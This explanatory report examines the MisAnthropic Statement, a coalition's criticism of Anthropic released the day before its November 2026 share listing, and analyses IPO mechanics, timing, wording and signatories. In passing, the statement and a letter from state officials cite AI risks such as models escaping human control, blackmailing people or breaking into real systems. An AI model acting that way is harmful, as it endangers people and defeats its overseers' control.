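# The MisAnthropic Statement and the Timing of Anthropic's Stock Market Listing

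## The company, the share sale and the statement in outline

The MisAnthropic Statement is a three-sentence public criticism of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. A coalition of academics, technologists and campaigners published it on November 18, 2026. The next day, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange after the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. The coalition chose the timing deliberately, since its introduction to the statement refers to the offering. Whether the timing made any difference depends a good deal on how shares get from a company to the public, and on when the buyers can no longer back out.

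### Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety

Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and had left over concerns about OpenAI's direction, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, as Oreskovic (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power and infrastructure at $900 billion over the coming years, with more than $70 billion due within twelve months.

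Anthropic puts safety at the centre of its public image and calls itself an AI safety and research company. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Senior staff describe the dangers of their own product in terms few other industries would use. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, but added that the risk from current models remained low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

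The stance has done Anthropic some harm. In late February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the defense secretary said this was because Amodei had refused to remove safeguards from its model, SAN reported. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says Anthropic has always fallen short on preventing harm and has used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a company can hold a belief sincerely and also profit from being known for it. SAN treated the coming IPO as a test of whether investors would pay a premium for a cautious AI company. If they would, an attack on Anthropic's reputation for caution could also lower its share price.

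Recursive self-improvement, a term that comes up constantly in this dispute, means AI systems building better AI systems, which can then build better ones. Fortune (September 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has argued that making later AI safe will take more powerful AI, but has also called racing toward self-improving models risky.

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's own policy on which safeguards its models need and when development should slow or stop. Anthropic has overhauled it, and the new version commits the company to transparency and to matching rivals' safety efforts. Fortune (June 2026) judged that the new version constrains Anthropic significantly less than the old one did. Anthropic called the change a pragmatic response to new political and competitive conditions.

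The Center for AI Safety works on the same risks from outside the industry. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety* describes it as a nonprofit that combines research, field-building (drawing more people into the subject) and public communication. So at least some of the criticism came from people who share Anthropic's stated worries about AI. The Center's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that it "joined" the coalition by signing. It probably did more than that, because the only contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the Center's domain, and the Center's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, is the last signatory listed. However, the website names no organiser.

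### From private company to first trade

A US IPO has eight steps: a confidential filing, a public prospectus, a roadshow, the collection of orders, the regulator's clearance, pricing, allotment and the first trade. Different people can still change their minds at each step.

In May 2026 Anthropic, still a private company, raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. On June 1 it took the first step toward a listing by confidentially sending a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. A confidential filing lets a company get the regulator's comments before the public sees its accounts. Anthropic said in a notice of a few lines that day that the filing gave it "the option to go public". Investors have no decision to make at this stage, because the company has not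 offered them any shares in the listing and can still drop the plan.

Three days later Anthropic published a report, *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) discussed the report alongside the filing and described it as a call for the major laboratories to slow down or pause. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes a more conditional passage from the report, in which Anthropic wrote that slowing the technology would likely be a good thing if it were possible to do so effectively. In September Amodei went further and urged the industry to slow development so that safety measures could catch up. Observers were therefore reading meaning into the timing of safety warnings around this IPO months before the MisAnthropic Statement, beginning with Anthropic's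 own report.

The second step is the public prospectus, the disclosure document for the sale, which makes up most of a filing called Form S-1. It describes the company's business, accounts, management and risks. Anthropic announced the public filing on October 26, 2026, and left the number of shares and the price range open. Investors can now read and assess the prospectus, but nobody can sell them shares yet. The company can still amend the document, or delay or withdraw the offering.

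SEC staff review the filing. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains that they check whether disclosure meets the rules and do not evaluate the merits of any IPO. They will withhold clearance if they have reason to believe the disclosure is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to investors. A critic who hoped to stop a sale through the regulator would therefore have to show that the prospectus is misleading. Arguing that the company is dangerous would not be enough, particularly if the danger is already disclosed in the prospectus.

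freewritings.law's *IPOs, Follow-On Offerings, Road Shows, and Earnings Guidance* (2018) describes SEC rules that also restrict what the company itself may say before filing, between filing and clearance, and after clearance, to stop it from improperly building interest in the offering. These limits don't apply to outside critics, who can publish when they like, and a company in the middle of an IPO presumably has less freedom than usual to answer them.

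The roadshow comes next, in which executives and the underwriters present the company to investors. Underwriters are the investment banks that manage and sell the offering, in this case including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Anthropic opened its roadshow on November 10, 2026 by announcing the proposed sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The only existing holders selling were the seven co-founders, who offered nearly 3.4 million shares each. Together they were selling just under 24 million shares, worth $1.75 billion at the middle of the price range.

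The top of the price range disappointed some people. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* that this price implied a valuation of $1.4 trillion, well below the $2 trillion some had suggested a few weeks earlier, and that the range was announced during a sell-off in AI stocks. In the roadshow video, Amodei spoke of "an age of miracles" if the company gets the technology right. He also told investors that Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully while running a viable business, so safety was part of the sales pitch.

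During the roadshow, the underwriters ask clients how many shares they would like and at what price, and compile the answers into an order book. These "indications of interest" are not binding. The company can raise or lower its price range in response, and clients can cut or cancel their orders. Most shares in an IPO usually go to institutions such as mutual funds and pension funds, but *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic was considering up to 20% for individuals. It quoted an analyst who called individuals' money "less sensitive to price". By November 12, two days into the roadshow, investors had reportedly ordered several times the number of shares on offer, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), which cited Bloomberg.

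Next the SEC declares the registration statement effective, and only then can the sellers accept offers. Standard legal wording, which Fidelity gives its customers, lets an investor withdraw an offer without any obligation until they receive notice of acceptance, which can be sent only after the effective date. In practice, brokers give customers a short time to withdraw. E*TRADE alerts its customers when the SEC clears a sale and gives them at least an hour to withdraw before their requests become binding. Schwab customers must affirm their requests after the company sets the price, or they receive no shares.

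Robinhood, a broker popular with small investors, does not require customers to reconfirm their orders if the final price falls within 20% of the announced range, according to its *About IPO Access*. Robinhood's *How to request IPO shares* states that customers can cancel until a confirmation window closes after final pricing. Someone who reads an alarming statement, hesitates and does nothing therefore stays in the sale at Robinhood but drops out of it at Schwab.

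The deadlines vary as well. A fourth broker, Public, accepts changes until 4 pm Eastern time on the day before the IPO, according to its *How do I request shares in an IPO?*. In the sample timetable in Alpaca's *US IPOs (Initial Public Offerings)*, customers get a final 60-minute notice at 3 pm on a Wednesday, and the broker allots shares just after 7 am the next day. These are general rules, and the timing differs from sale to sale. Still, they put the last chance to withdraw in the final day before trading, so a warning on the eve of trading could reach some small investors in time and others too late.

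Once it has clearance, the company sets the offer price on the underwriters' recommendation. A higher price raises more money for the company. The underwriters usually earn a percentage of the price, so they also benefit from a higher one, but they have to sell every share to clients who want a low price. Until the price is set, the company can cut it or postpone the sale if it loses confidence or orders fall. Anthropic set its price at $83 on November 18, above its range.

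The underwriters then decide who gets shares and how many, a step called allotment. Once they have accepted an order, the buyer can no longer cancel it. About 1,200 institutions asked for Anthropic shares and more than half received none, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by the Chinese financial site 中财网 in *Anthropic“超级IPO”* (2026). If an institution had pulled out at the last minute, another would probably have taken its shares, and the sale would have gone ahead at the same size.

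The last step is the first trade. In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, McQue (2026) confirmed for NPR that Anthropic's took place on Nasdaq on November 19. From then on, anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares, and holders can sell unless they have agreed to wait. Founders, employees and early investors typically agree not to sell for about 180 days, so the shares available in the first days are mostly those sold in the IPO. The SEC staff warn that such a small supply can sharply raise the price of a sought-after share. They add that underwriters may buy shares in the first days to keep the price from falling far below the offer price. An early share price therefore reflects a good deal more than investors' opinion of the company.

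### The statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns of recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first, and that the company trades on a reputation for safety while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The statement concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and calls on the public to reject what it regards as a reckless attempt to amass power.

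The MisAnthropic Statement appeared 23 days after investors received Anthropic's prospectus and six days after the first reports that orders far exceeded the shares on offer. Its publication a day before trading raises the questions of what a public warning can change at that point and how anyone would know.

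## The order of events on November 18 and 19

The Center for AI Safety announced the MisAnthropic Statement on X at 10:04 am New York time on Wednesday, November 18, 2026. News outlets first reported Anthropic's $83 offer price about seven hours later, at about 5 pm, and the shares began trading on Thursday. It is accurate to say that the announcement came "a day before trading", but readers could easily and wrongly assume that the price had already been set. Investors had probably placed most of their orders before the announcement, because the underwriters had planned to close the order book on Tuesday afternoon.

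| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, November 16, 6:57 am | The Thursday trading date is public by now |
| Tuesday, November 17, 8:58 am | First word that the price will be at the top of the range or above |
| Tuesday, November 17, 4:00 pm | Planned close of the order book |
| Wednesday, November 18, 10:00 am | The offer to individuals in Europe and Switzerland ends |
| Wednesday, November 18, 10:04 am | The Center for AI Safety announces the statement on X |
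| Wednesday, November 18, 12:10 pm | Press coverage of the statement has begun |
| Wednesday, November 18, 5:01 pm | News outlets are reporting the $83 price |
| Wednesday, November 18, 5:47 to 6:45 pm | Anthropic announces the price at some point in this hour |
| Thursday, November 19, 9:30 am | Nasdaq opens, and Anthropic's first trade follows that day |
| Friday, November 20 | The sale closes |

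### Dating the announcement

The 10:04 am figure comes from the announcement's post number, 2123069814663160304. X builds the time of posting into every such number. Its system counts the milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010 and then adds 22 binary digits, which record the machine that issued the number and the order of issue. Dividing by 2^22 (4,194,304) and dropping the fraction strips those digits off again. Adding 1,288,834,974,657 converts the count to standard computer time, which starts in 1970:

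2,123,069,814,663,160,304 ÷ 4,194,304 = 506,179,288,545

506,179,288,545 + 1,288,834,974,657 = 1,795,014,263,202

That many milliseconds after the start of 1970 is 15:04:23 UTC on November 18, or 10:04:23 am in New York. The method can be checked against a post with a known time. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO Draws $10 Billion-Plus Orders, Pricing at Top of Range* (2026) reproduces post 2122703865267322998 and gives its time as 9:50 am on November 17, and the same arithmetic gives 9:50:14.

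The statement's website may have gone up before the X post. *The MisAnthropic Statement* does not give an hour of publication. The Center for AI Safety dated its press release November 18 and described the statement as "Published today", so the earliest possible time is midnight. The latest is 12:10 pm New York time, when the German site Dr. Web published a report on it, *Prominente Koalition* (Seyfferth, 2026). An earlier launch would change little, since even midnight was eight hours after the planned close of the order book.

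Two other sources make the Center's role clearer than its press release did. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center organised the statement. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described it in the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, as "led by CAIS" (the Center).

### The order book and the trading date

The trading date was public by Monday, November 16. That morning, *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace* (Dina, 2026) described the IPO as heading for a Thursday debut.

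The evidence for when the order book closed is good but second-hand. On Tuesday morning 24/7 Wall St. relayed a Bloomberg report that the book would close at 4 pm that day, 18 hours before the X post. *Anthropic认购接近7倍，承销商预计17日停止收单* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese site DoNews, reported that Fidelity would stop taking customers' orders at the same hour. It also cautioned that nobody could yet confirm the Tuesday close, since Reuters expected the roadshow to run until Wednesday. Bloomberg and Reuters may both be right, because executives can keep meeting investors after the banks stop taking orders. The banks may also have accepted a few late changes.

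Demand was very high by then. *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported orders for about six times the shares on offer on November 12, and Dina reported close to seven times by the following Sunday. *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026) gave the total in dollars but described the orders as nonbinding and padded. Investors tend to ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive a small fraction of their order. The two measures roughly agree, since seven times the original 825 million shares at $83 is $479 billion.

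According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO pricing at top of range or above, signaling strong demand* (2026), the banks were also guiding investors to the top of the $70 to $78 range or higher, and this was public by 8:58 am on Tuesday, 25 hours before the statement.

### The price and the size of the sale

Bloomberg reported the $83 price first, according to Dina's (2026) *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*. Compton's (2026) *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range* reported it on the Fox Business site by 5:01 pm. Anthropic had still not announced anything when Dina published at 5:47 pm, and the Associated Press' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) credited the figure to "multiple reports". The company had confirmed the price by 6:45 pm, according to ABC News' *Anthropic announces price of $83 per share for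 IPO* (2026).

These times show when the public learned the price. The company and its banks must have agreed on it somewhat earlier, most likely after the US stock market closed at 4 pm, as is usual. They may have had a number in mind since Tuesday evening, when they could first see a complete order book.

In its pricing announcement, Anthropic (2026) reported a sale of 980 million shares, 19% more than the 825 million planned, at a price 6% above the top of its range. The company sold 956,351,354 of the shares, and the other 23,648,646 came from the founders.

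The press published several totals for the money raised, which differ only in which shares they count. Ruwitch (2026), in *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*, used the simplest one, 980 million shares at $83 each. Other totals, such as the one in NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026), include a private placement, a sale of shares to selected buyers outside the public offering. In its closing announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed those buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. They bought 313 million shares of a separate class at $83 each. The closing figures also include 147 million extra shares that the underwriters bought by exercising their option in full.

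| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $64.3 or $64.4 billion | 825 million shares at $78, the most the original plan could raise | ABC News; The Straits Times |
| At least $68 billion | 825 million shares at $83, before the new size was known | Dina |
| $81.3 billion | 980 million shares at $83 | Ruwitch |
| $93.5 billion | The same plus the underwriters' 147 million extra shares | Anthropic |
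| More than $107 billion | $81.3 billion plus the $26 billion private placement | NPR |
| $119.5 billion | $93.5 billion plus the private placement | Anthropic |

The sale was a record with or without the underwriters' extra shares. By Dina's account, SpaceX, the previous record holder, raised $75 billion in June, or $86.2 billion with its underwriters' extra shares. Anthropic's corresponding figures are $81.3 billion and $93.5 billion. SpaceX still had the higher valuation at listing, $1.77 trillion against about $1.49 trillion for Anthropic. Anthropic's valuation is "fully diluted", meaning it counts shares the company has promised, for instance through staff stock options, as well as existing ones. At $83 each, that is about 18 billion shares, so the public offering was a little over 5% of the company.

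### When an order becomes binding

Investors who had placed orders by Tuesday afternoon had not yet bought anything. Their orders were nonbinding indications of interest, because a binding order would amount to a sale, and Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933 forbids sales before the SEC clears the offering. The SEC cleared Anthropic's offering on November 18. Anthropic's announcement does not give the hour, but companies usually ask for clearance late in the afternoon, shortly before they set the price. Investors became committed only when the banks accepted their orders after pricing.

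That moment, the time of sale, matters a good deal in US law. Buyers used to receive the final prospectus after they had committed to buy, and a seller could try to cure an earlier omission by correcting it there. The SEC ended this defence in 2005 with Rule 159. If a buyer sues over a misleading prospectus or sales pitch, the court must consider what the seller had conveyed by the time of sale and ignore anything conveyed later. The buyer's own knowledge also matters, because the main provisions of the Act give no remedy to someone who already knew about the falsehood or omission.

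The coalition published its statement before the time of sale, so US investors could still consider it before committing to buy. Anthropic and its banks had until Wednesday evening to fill any gap they thought the statement exposed in the prospectus, for example by filing a short supplement and sending it to investors. A buyer who had only read the statement seems unlikely to lose the right to sue later, because reading an accusation is different from knowing that a prospectus is wrong.

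### What the statement could still change at 10 am

Anthropic had opened the sale to Europeans, as Dina reported on November 12. According to 杨, the offer to individual investors in Europe and Switzerland closed under the European prospectus at 10 am New York time on Wednesday, four minutes before the Center posted on X. These investors are the only group for whom an earlier launch of the website might have made a difference.

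Americans had longer to back out. If the brokers' general rules applied to this sale, E*TRADE and Schwab customers still had a last chance to do so. Robinhood customers did not have to reconfirm because $83 was close enough to the price range, so anyone with doubts would have had to cancel without being prompted.

Institutions could cut or cancel their orders too, though few were likely to. A large fund usually takes days or weeks to decide on an investment of this size, with analysts and a committee, and seven hours left little time to reconsider. Withdrawals would have had to be enormous to shrink the sale. If individuals received the full 20% that Anthropic had considered setting aside for them, they bought about $16 billion of shares. Unfilled orders came to about $400 billion, so even if much of that was padding, the banks could have replaced every individual buyer.

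The statement could more easily have affected the price, because the company and its banks had not yet set it. Before Wednesday evening, Anthropic had been considering a price "well above $80", according to Dina, and the final price of $83 is only a little above. None of the reports from pricing night attributes that figure to the statement, though a critic of the company could suggest a link. The falling stock market was a more obvious reason for a lower price. The Nasdaq 100 index had fallen 13% from its peak in early October, and the broader Nasdaq Composite lost about 2.5% on November 16 alone. Both the price and the number of shares were still higher than originally planned.

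The statement had the most time to influence the opening trade. Nasdaq opened at 9:30 am on Thursday, more than 23 hours after the X post, and newly listed shares usually start trading somewhat later, after an auction. People thinking of buying in the market also had other reasons for caution. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) quoted the chief investment officer of Brooks Macdonald, an investment firm, who found the valuation "too rich for our tastes". The billionaire investor Ken Fisher told Newsweek on Wednesday that people should think twice about buying. Neither man's reported comments concerned AI safety, so it is hard to trace any reluctance among buyers to the coalition.

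### What Anthropic could say in reply

After a company files to sell shares and before the SEC clears the filing, US law treats almost any written material that promotes the shares as an offer. The company can make written offers only through the prospectus or through documents that SEC rules link to it, which is why Anthropic's pricing announcement included the sentence "The offering is being made only by means of a prospectus." Buyers may be able to demand their money back from a company that breaks these rules, so lawyers tend to advise saying little.

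A company can still reply under the rules. It may keep publishing the factual business information it normally gives to customers, correct an error, or refer people to the prospectus. It can also say more if it files what it said with the SEC. Google did this in 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with its founders during the IPO and the company added the text to its prospectus.

On November 18, Anthropic could safely have denied a specific factual claim. A long essay on why it was the most responsible company in AI would have been riskier, because safety was part of its pitch to investors and such an essay could look like advertising for the shares. Even so, City AM reported that Anthropic promoted its "strongest safeguards" during the IPO push. The rules probably affected the length and tone of any answer, but they cannot by themselves explain a failure to answer.

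### The choice of date

The organisers linked the statement to the share sale. The coalition introduced it "In light of its public offering", and the Center's press release begins "Ahead of Anthropic's upcoming initial public offering". Both phrases would have fitted any day in the previous three weeks, so they do not show why the organisers chose November 18.

The argument for releasing the statement on the eve of trading is that it would attract more attention. Every business desk was covering Anthropic that Wednesday, so criticism of the company could become part of the day's main story. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) was published at 5:04 pm, within minutes of the first price reports, and mentioned the IPO in its headline. Constantin's article appeared on Thursday morning before the market opened. By November 24 the statement had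 more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. The statement might have done as well in October, since famous signatories attract coverage at any time.

Publishing weeks earlier would have given investors time to act. The coalition could hardly have published much before October 26, when the prospectus became public, because one of the Center's charges was that Anthropic pitched recursive self-improvement to public investors as a core advantage. If it had published in late October, fund managers could have raised the charges with Amodei and other executives at roadshow meetings, and SEC staff could have asked for more disclosure if they saw a need. Anthropic would have been under the same publicity rules, but it would have had enough time to answer properly in an amended prospectus, and investors could have compared the two sides before ordering shares.

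The coalition could also have released the statement during the roadshow, from November 10, when the press was already following the sale closely and the order book was open. Even on the morning of Monday, November 16, with the Thursday date public, investors still had a day and a half to place or change orders before the planned close. By waiting until Wednesday, the coalition gave up that time to release the statement two days closer to the first trade. Such a delay matters little to campaigners who mainly want to reach politicians, the public or Anthropic's own staff, but it is a poor choice for anyone trying to keep investors out of the IPO, since most investors had already made up their minds by then.

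## Whether the statement was a warning to investors

The MisAnthropic Statement was not a warning to investors in the ordinary sense. The signatories accused Anthropic of recklessness and hypocrisy but did not say whether its shares were worth buying. However, the organisers tied the statement to the share sale, and one signatory separately and explicitly warned investors. Headline writers then exaggerated the connection.

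### The wording

*The MisAnthropic Statement* consists of a short introduction and three sentences. In the first, the signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be first with self-improving AI, even though the company itself warns that the technology "could concentrate power and escape human control". This danger is to everyone, and is no greater for shareholders than for anyone else.

The signatories mention investors once, in the statement's second sentence, where they write that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" even though it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for "self-serving regulation". This is the best evidence for reading the statement as a warning to investors, because it implies that Anthropic has misled the people buying its shares. Investors who paid more because they thought the company was unusually careful would want to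 know if the care was only branding. But the signatories don't explicitly say that Anthropic misled investors, and they make the same complaint on behalf of employees and the public.

In the third sentence, the signatories write that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that "we" must reject a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". They do not define "we" or explain what rejecting the attempt involves. It could mean refusing to buy the shares, but it could also mean voting for stricter laws, cancelling a Claude subscription or turning down a job offer. If the signatories wanted people to boycott the sale, they could have asked them to, but they did not.

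The statement also contains no valuation, forecast or mention of losses, so a rise in Anthropic's share price would not prove it wrong. An investor who cared only about profit might even find it encouraging, because the coalition says Anthropic is trying to be first to an enormously powerful technology, has loosened promises that could have slowed it down, and is lobbying for rules that suit it. Shareholders could still lose a lot of money if such conduct led to an accident, a lawsuit, a hostile new law or the departure of key staff, but the statement mentions none of these.

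The introduction's phrase "In light of its public offering" gives a reason for the statement's timing, but it contains no objection to the offering or request that anyone avoid it.

### What the organisers and signatories added

The subtitle of the Center for AI Safety's press release also describes the coalition as challenging "Anthropic’s Safety Branding Ahead of IPO". The text describes a "disconnect" between that branding and Anthropic's attempt to build self-improving AI and consolidate power.

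Investors play a larger part in the Center's three charges, which Constantin summarised, than in the statement. The Center alleges that Anthropic pitches recursive self-improvement to public-market investors as a core advantage while warning the world about it, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy in February, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The first charge is more specific than anything in the statement because it concerns what Anthropic told the people it was selling shares to. But the Center used it to argue that Anthropic is inconsistent, and did not argue that the pitch would cost investors money.

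The Center also distributed its press release over a financial newswire, which reaches traders as well as newsrooms. It evidently wanted business readers to see the statement, but the choice shows little else, because organisations of all kinds use these services to reach reporters.

Stephen Casper, an assistant professor at the Harvard Kennedy School who signed the statement, wrote in his own post that Anthropic poses "unacceptable risks to investors". That is clearly a warning to investors, but the statement contains nothing like it.

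On the day trading began, another signatory made a purely moral case in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). The writer was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI. He asked whether expecting to be more careful than your competitors is enough to justify building something that could kill everyone, and whether being paid billions of dollars changes the answer. He had no confident answer, but argued that anyone who takes on the job must also do everything they can to "change the circumstances" that seem to require it. He discussed money as something that might cloud the judgement of Anthropic's leaders, and did not address returns to shareholders.

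The Center's own later summary supports the same reading. Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in their November 24 newsletter that the statement had "highlighted Anthropic’s risk-taking", and they described the risks as coming from the company's AI development.

### The headlines

Combs focused the story on the share sale. The headline in The National, a newspaper based in Abu Dhabi, quoted petitioners as saying the IPO was not worth "risking lives of loved ones". That phrase is not in the statement or its introduction. The newspaper filed the article under "Investing" and ran it with a photograph of protest messages against the IPO outside Anthropic's headquarters. A reader who saw only the headline and the picture would reasonably conclude that the petitioners wanted to stop the sale. The line below the headline, which says critics accuse the company of retreating on its promises about regulation,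 is closer to what they signed.

At The Next Web, Constantin took the headline's main words, "Not a safe AI company", from the statement. A second headline on the same page says Nobel and Turing winners called Anthropic unsafe "before IPO", but that phrase only indicates when they did so.

The Swiss site Watson opened its headline with the timing. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported that leading AI figures were warning against Anthropic "right on time for the stock market launch" (translated from the headline). The word "warn" is Watson's, and the statement itself describes only Anthropic as warning anyone.

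The organisers mentioned the IPO in their own subtitle, so they had little reason to complain when reporters mentioned it too. They also linked the statement to the IPO's timing and attacked Anthropic's branding. The National introduced the idea that the sale was the thing to object to, and Watson presented the statement as a warning. None of the three headlines suggested that buyers would lose money.

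### Who signed

Constantin observed that the coalition's members "rarely agree on anything about AI". Soares and other safety researchers signed the statement, as did Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed, as did Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI.

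Meindertsma presumably objects to racing as such and Verdon presumably doesn't, but both can oppose one company gaining too much power. Hendrycks described the shared concern as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". People who differ this much about where AI is going are unlikely to agree on what an AI company is worth, so they probably could never have reached a joint verdict on the shares.

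Some of the signatories once looked like Anthropic's natural allies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. That makes the statement partly a quarrel among people who share the same fears about AI, which would help explain why its language is moral rather than financial.

The list also includes the Nobel prize winners Oliver Hart, in economics, and Sheldon Glashow, in physics. Judea Pearl has the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Peter Scholze, James Maynard and David Mumford have Fields Medals, the best-known prize in mathematics. Their names attract attention and show that the concern extends well beyond AI specialists. But a Fields Medal does not qualify anyone to judge a company's accounts or its safety practices.

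A few signatories do have expertise that an investor might look for:

- Hart shared the 2016 economics prize for work on contracts, including the question of who should have the right to decide when a contract cannot cover every situation. This is directly relevant to Anthropic, whose safety pledges are promises that the company itself can rewrite.
- Katharina Pistor, a professor of comparative law at Columbia, studies how law creates and protects private wealth.
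- Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, now runs the Safe AI Fund.
- Joseph Jacks founded OSS Capital, which invests in open-source software companies.

Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig, both of Harvard Law School, are better known for constitutional law. Hart's and Pistor's signatures add some weight to the complaints about weakened pledges and self-serving regulation. The signatures are no help to an investor in judging whether $83 was a fair price, because neither scholar signed anything about the price.

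Some signatories have business interests that should make an investor more cautious about the statement. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another company, River AI. Wolf's company benefits when customers choose open models over closed ones such as Claude. These interests do not make the charges false, and most of the signatories are academics and campaigners.

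The website gives names and positions for just over 90 people. Frank counted about 430 signatories by Thursday evening in Switzerland, when it was about 3:30 pm in New York. This was near the end of the first day of trading, some 29 hours after the Center's post on X. The number passed 1,000 by the following Tuesday, so more than half signed after most of the first day's trading was over. An investor deciding on Wednesday would have seen a much shorter list.

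The growing number of signatures measures public support more than expert opinion, because the form on the statement's website requires only a name and an email address, which the organisers confirm by email. Title and affiliation are optional, and a signatory's affiliation does not commit their employer. Mary Rasenberger signed as chief executive of the Authors Guild, for example, but the guild did not sign. Ten of the people named on the site give a Harvard connection, but their signatures are not an endorsement by the university. Institutions that did not sign did not necessarily disagree with the statement. Hendrycks has said that some groups were afraid to sign.

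### Warnings written with investors in mind

The investor Ken Fisher gave a much more direct warning on the same day. Krudy (2026), in *Investors Should Beware Anthropic’s IPO*, reported Fisher's advice to consider waiting for a better time to buy. Fisher's reasoning applies to almost any IPO. The seller times the sale for its own benefit, so a patient buyer can usually get a better deal long after the listing. Fisher also thought that Anthropic was "probably overpriced" and that enthusiasm for AI shares had peaked in May and June. An index of 30 semiconductor companies had fallen 34% from its June high.

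Fisher was not worried about the technology and expects AI to do great things, though more slowly than its promoters think. Krudy reported that Will Hobbs of Brooks Macdonald, who also found the shares too expensive, mentioned uncertainty about the size of Anthropic's market and about its "moats", the advantages that keep competitors out. An investor's view of what the shares are worth need not depend on whether they think Anthropic is safe or accept the MisAnthropic Statement.

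Officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico raised safety and money together in a letter to Dario Amodei and Anthropic's board. They asked the company to deal with three matters before trading began, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026). The Chinese financial site published its article at 7:50 am New York time on November 18, so the letter was public slightly before the Center announced the statement.

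The officials wanted Anthropic to explain how it would manage the catastrophic risks it had warned about, including loss of human control and models that blackmail people or break into real systems. They also wanted shareholders to have real power over the company's leaders. Anthropic's co-founders control 50.1% of the votes and would keep tight control of the company even if they owned only 10% of it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from shareholders, elects directors and can remove up to three of them. The officials proposed an end date for the founders' special rights and asked for more information about how the trust works. Anthropic has defended the arrangement as a way to protect its safety mission from short-term commercial pressure.

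The officials' last request was the most useful one for an investor. They asked Anthropic to commit to public reports on how delaying a model release would affect its revenue, cash flow, liquidity, debt payments and profits. Anthropic says it wants AI development to slow down, but its valuation depends on rapid growth. If it holds back a model for safety reasons, its shareholders will bear much of the cost, so they would like to know how large it might be. The coalition had accused the company of recklessness over a similar contradiction between its warnings and its business.

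The two groups might not want the same outcome. Giving shareholders more power could make Anthropic more accountable, but they could also use it to demand faster releases. Someone who signed the MisAnthropic Statement because they fear a race might reasonably want shareholders to have less influence.

The officials were explicit that they wanted to protect public employees. Brooke Lierman, Maryland's comptroller, said the retirement security of teachers, firefighters, police officers and state employees was at risk. But the letter had much the same timing problem as the statement, because a company cannot redesign its voting structure in a day. The officials may have hoped mainly to put their demands on record for later.

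Others had raised investors' concerns in time for Anthropic to respond. In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged the company to pause its IPO plans until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, published a letter urging caution about the sale.

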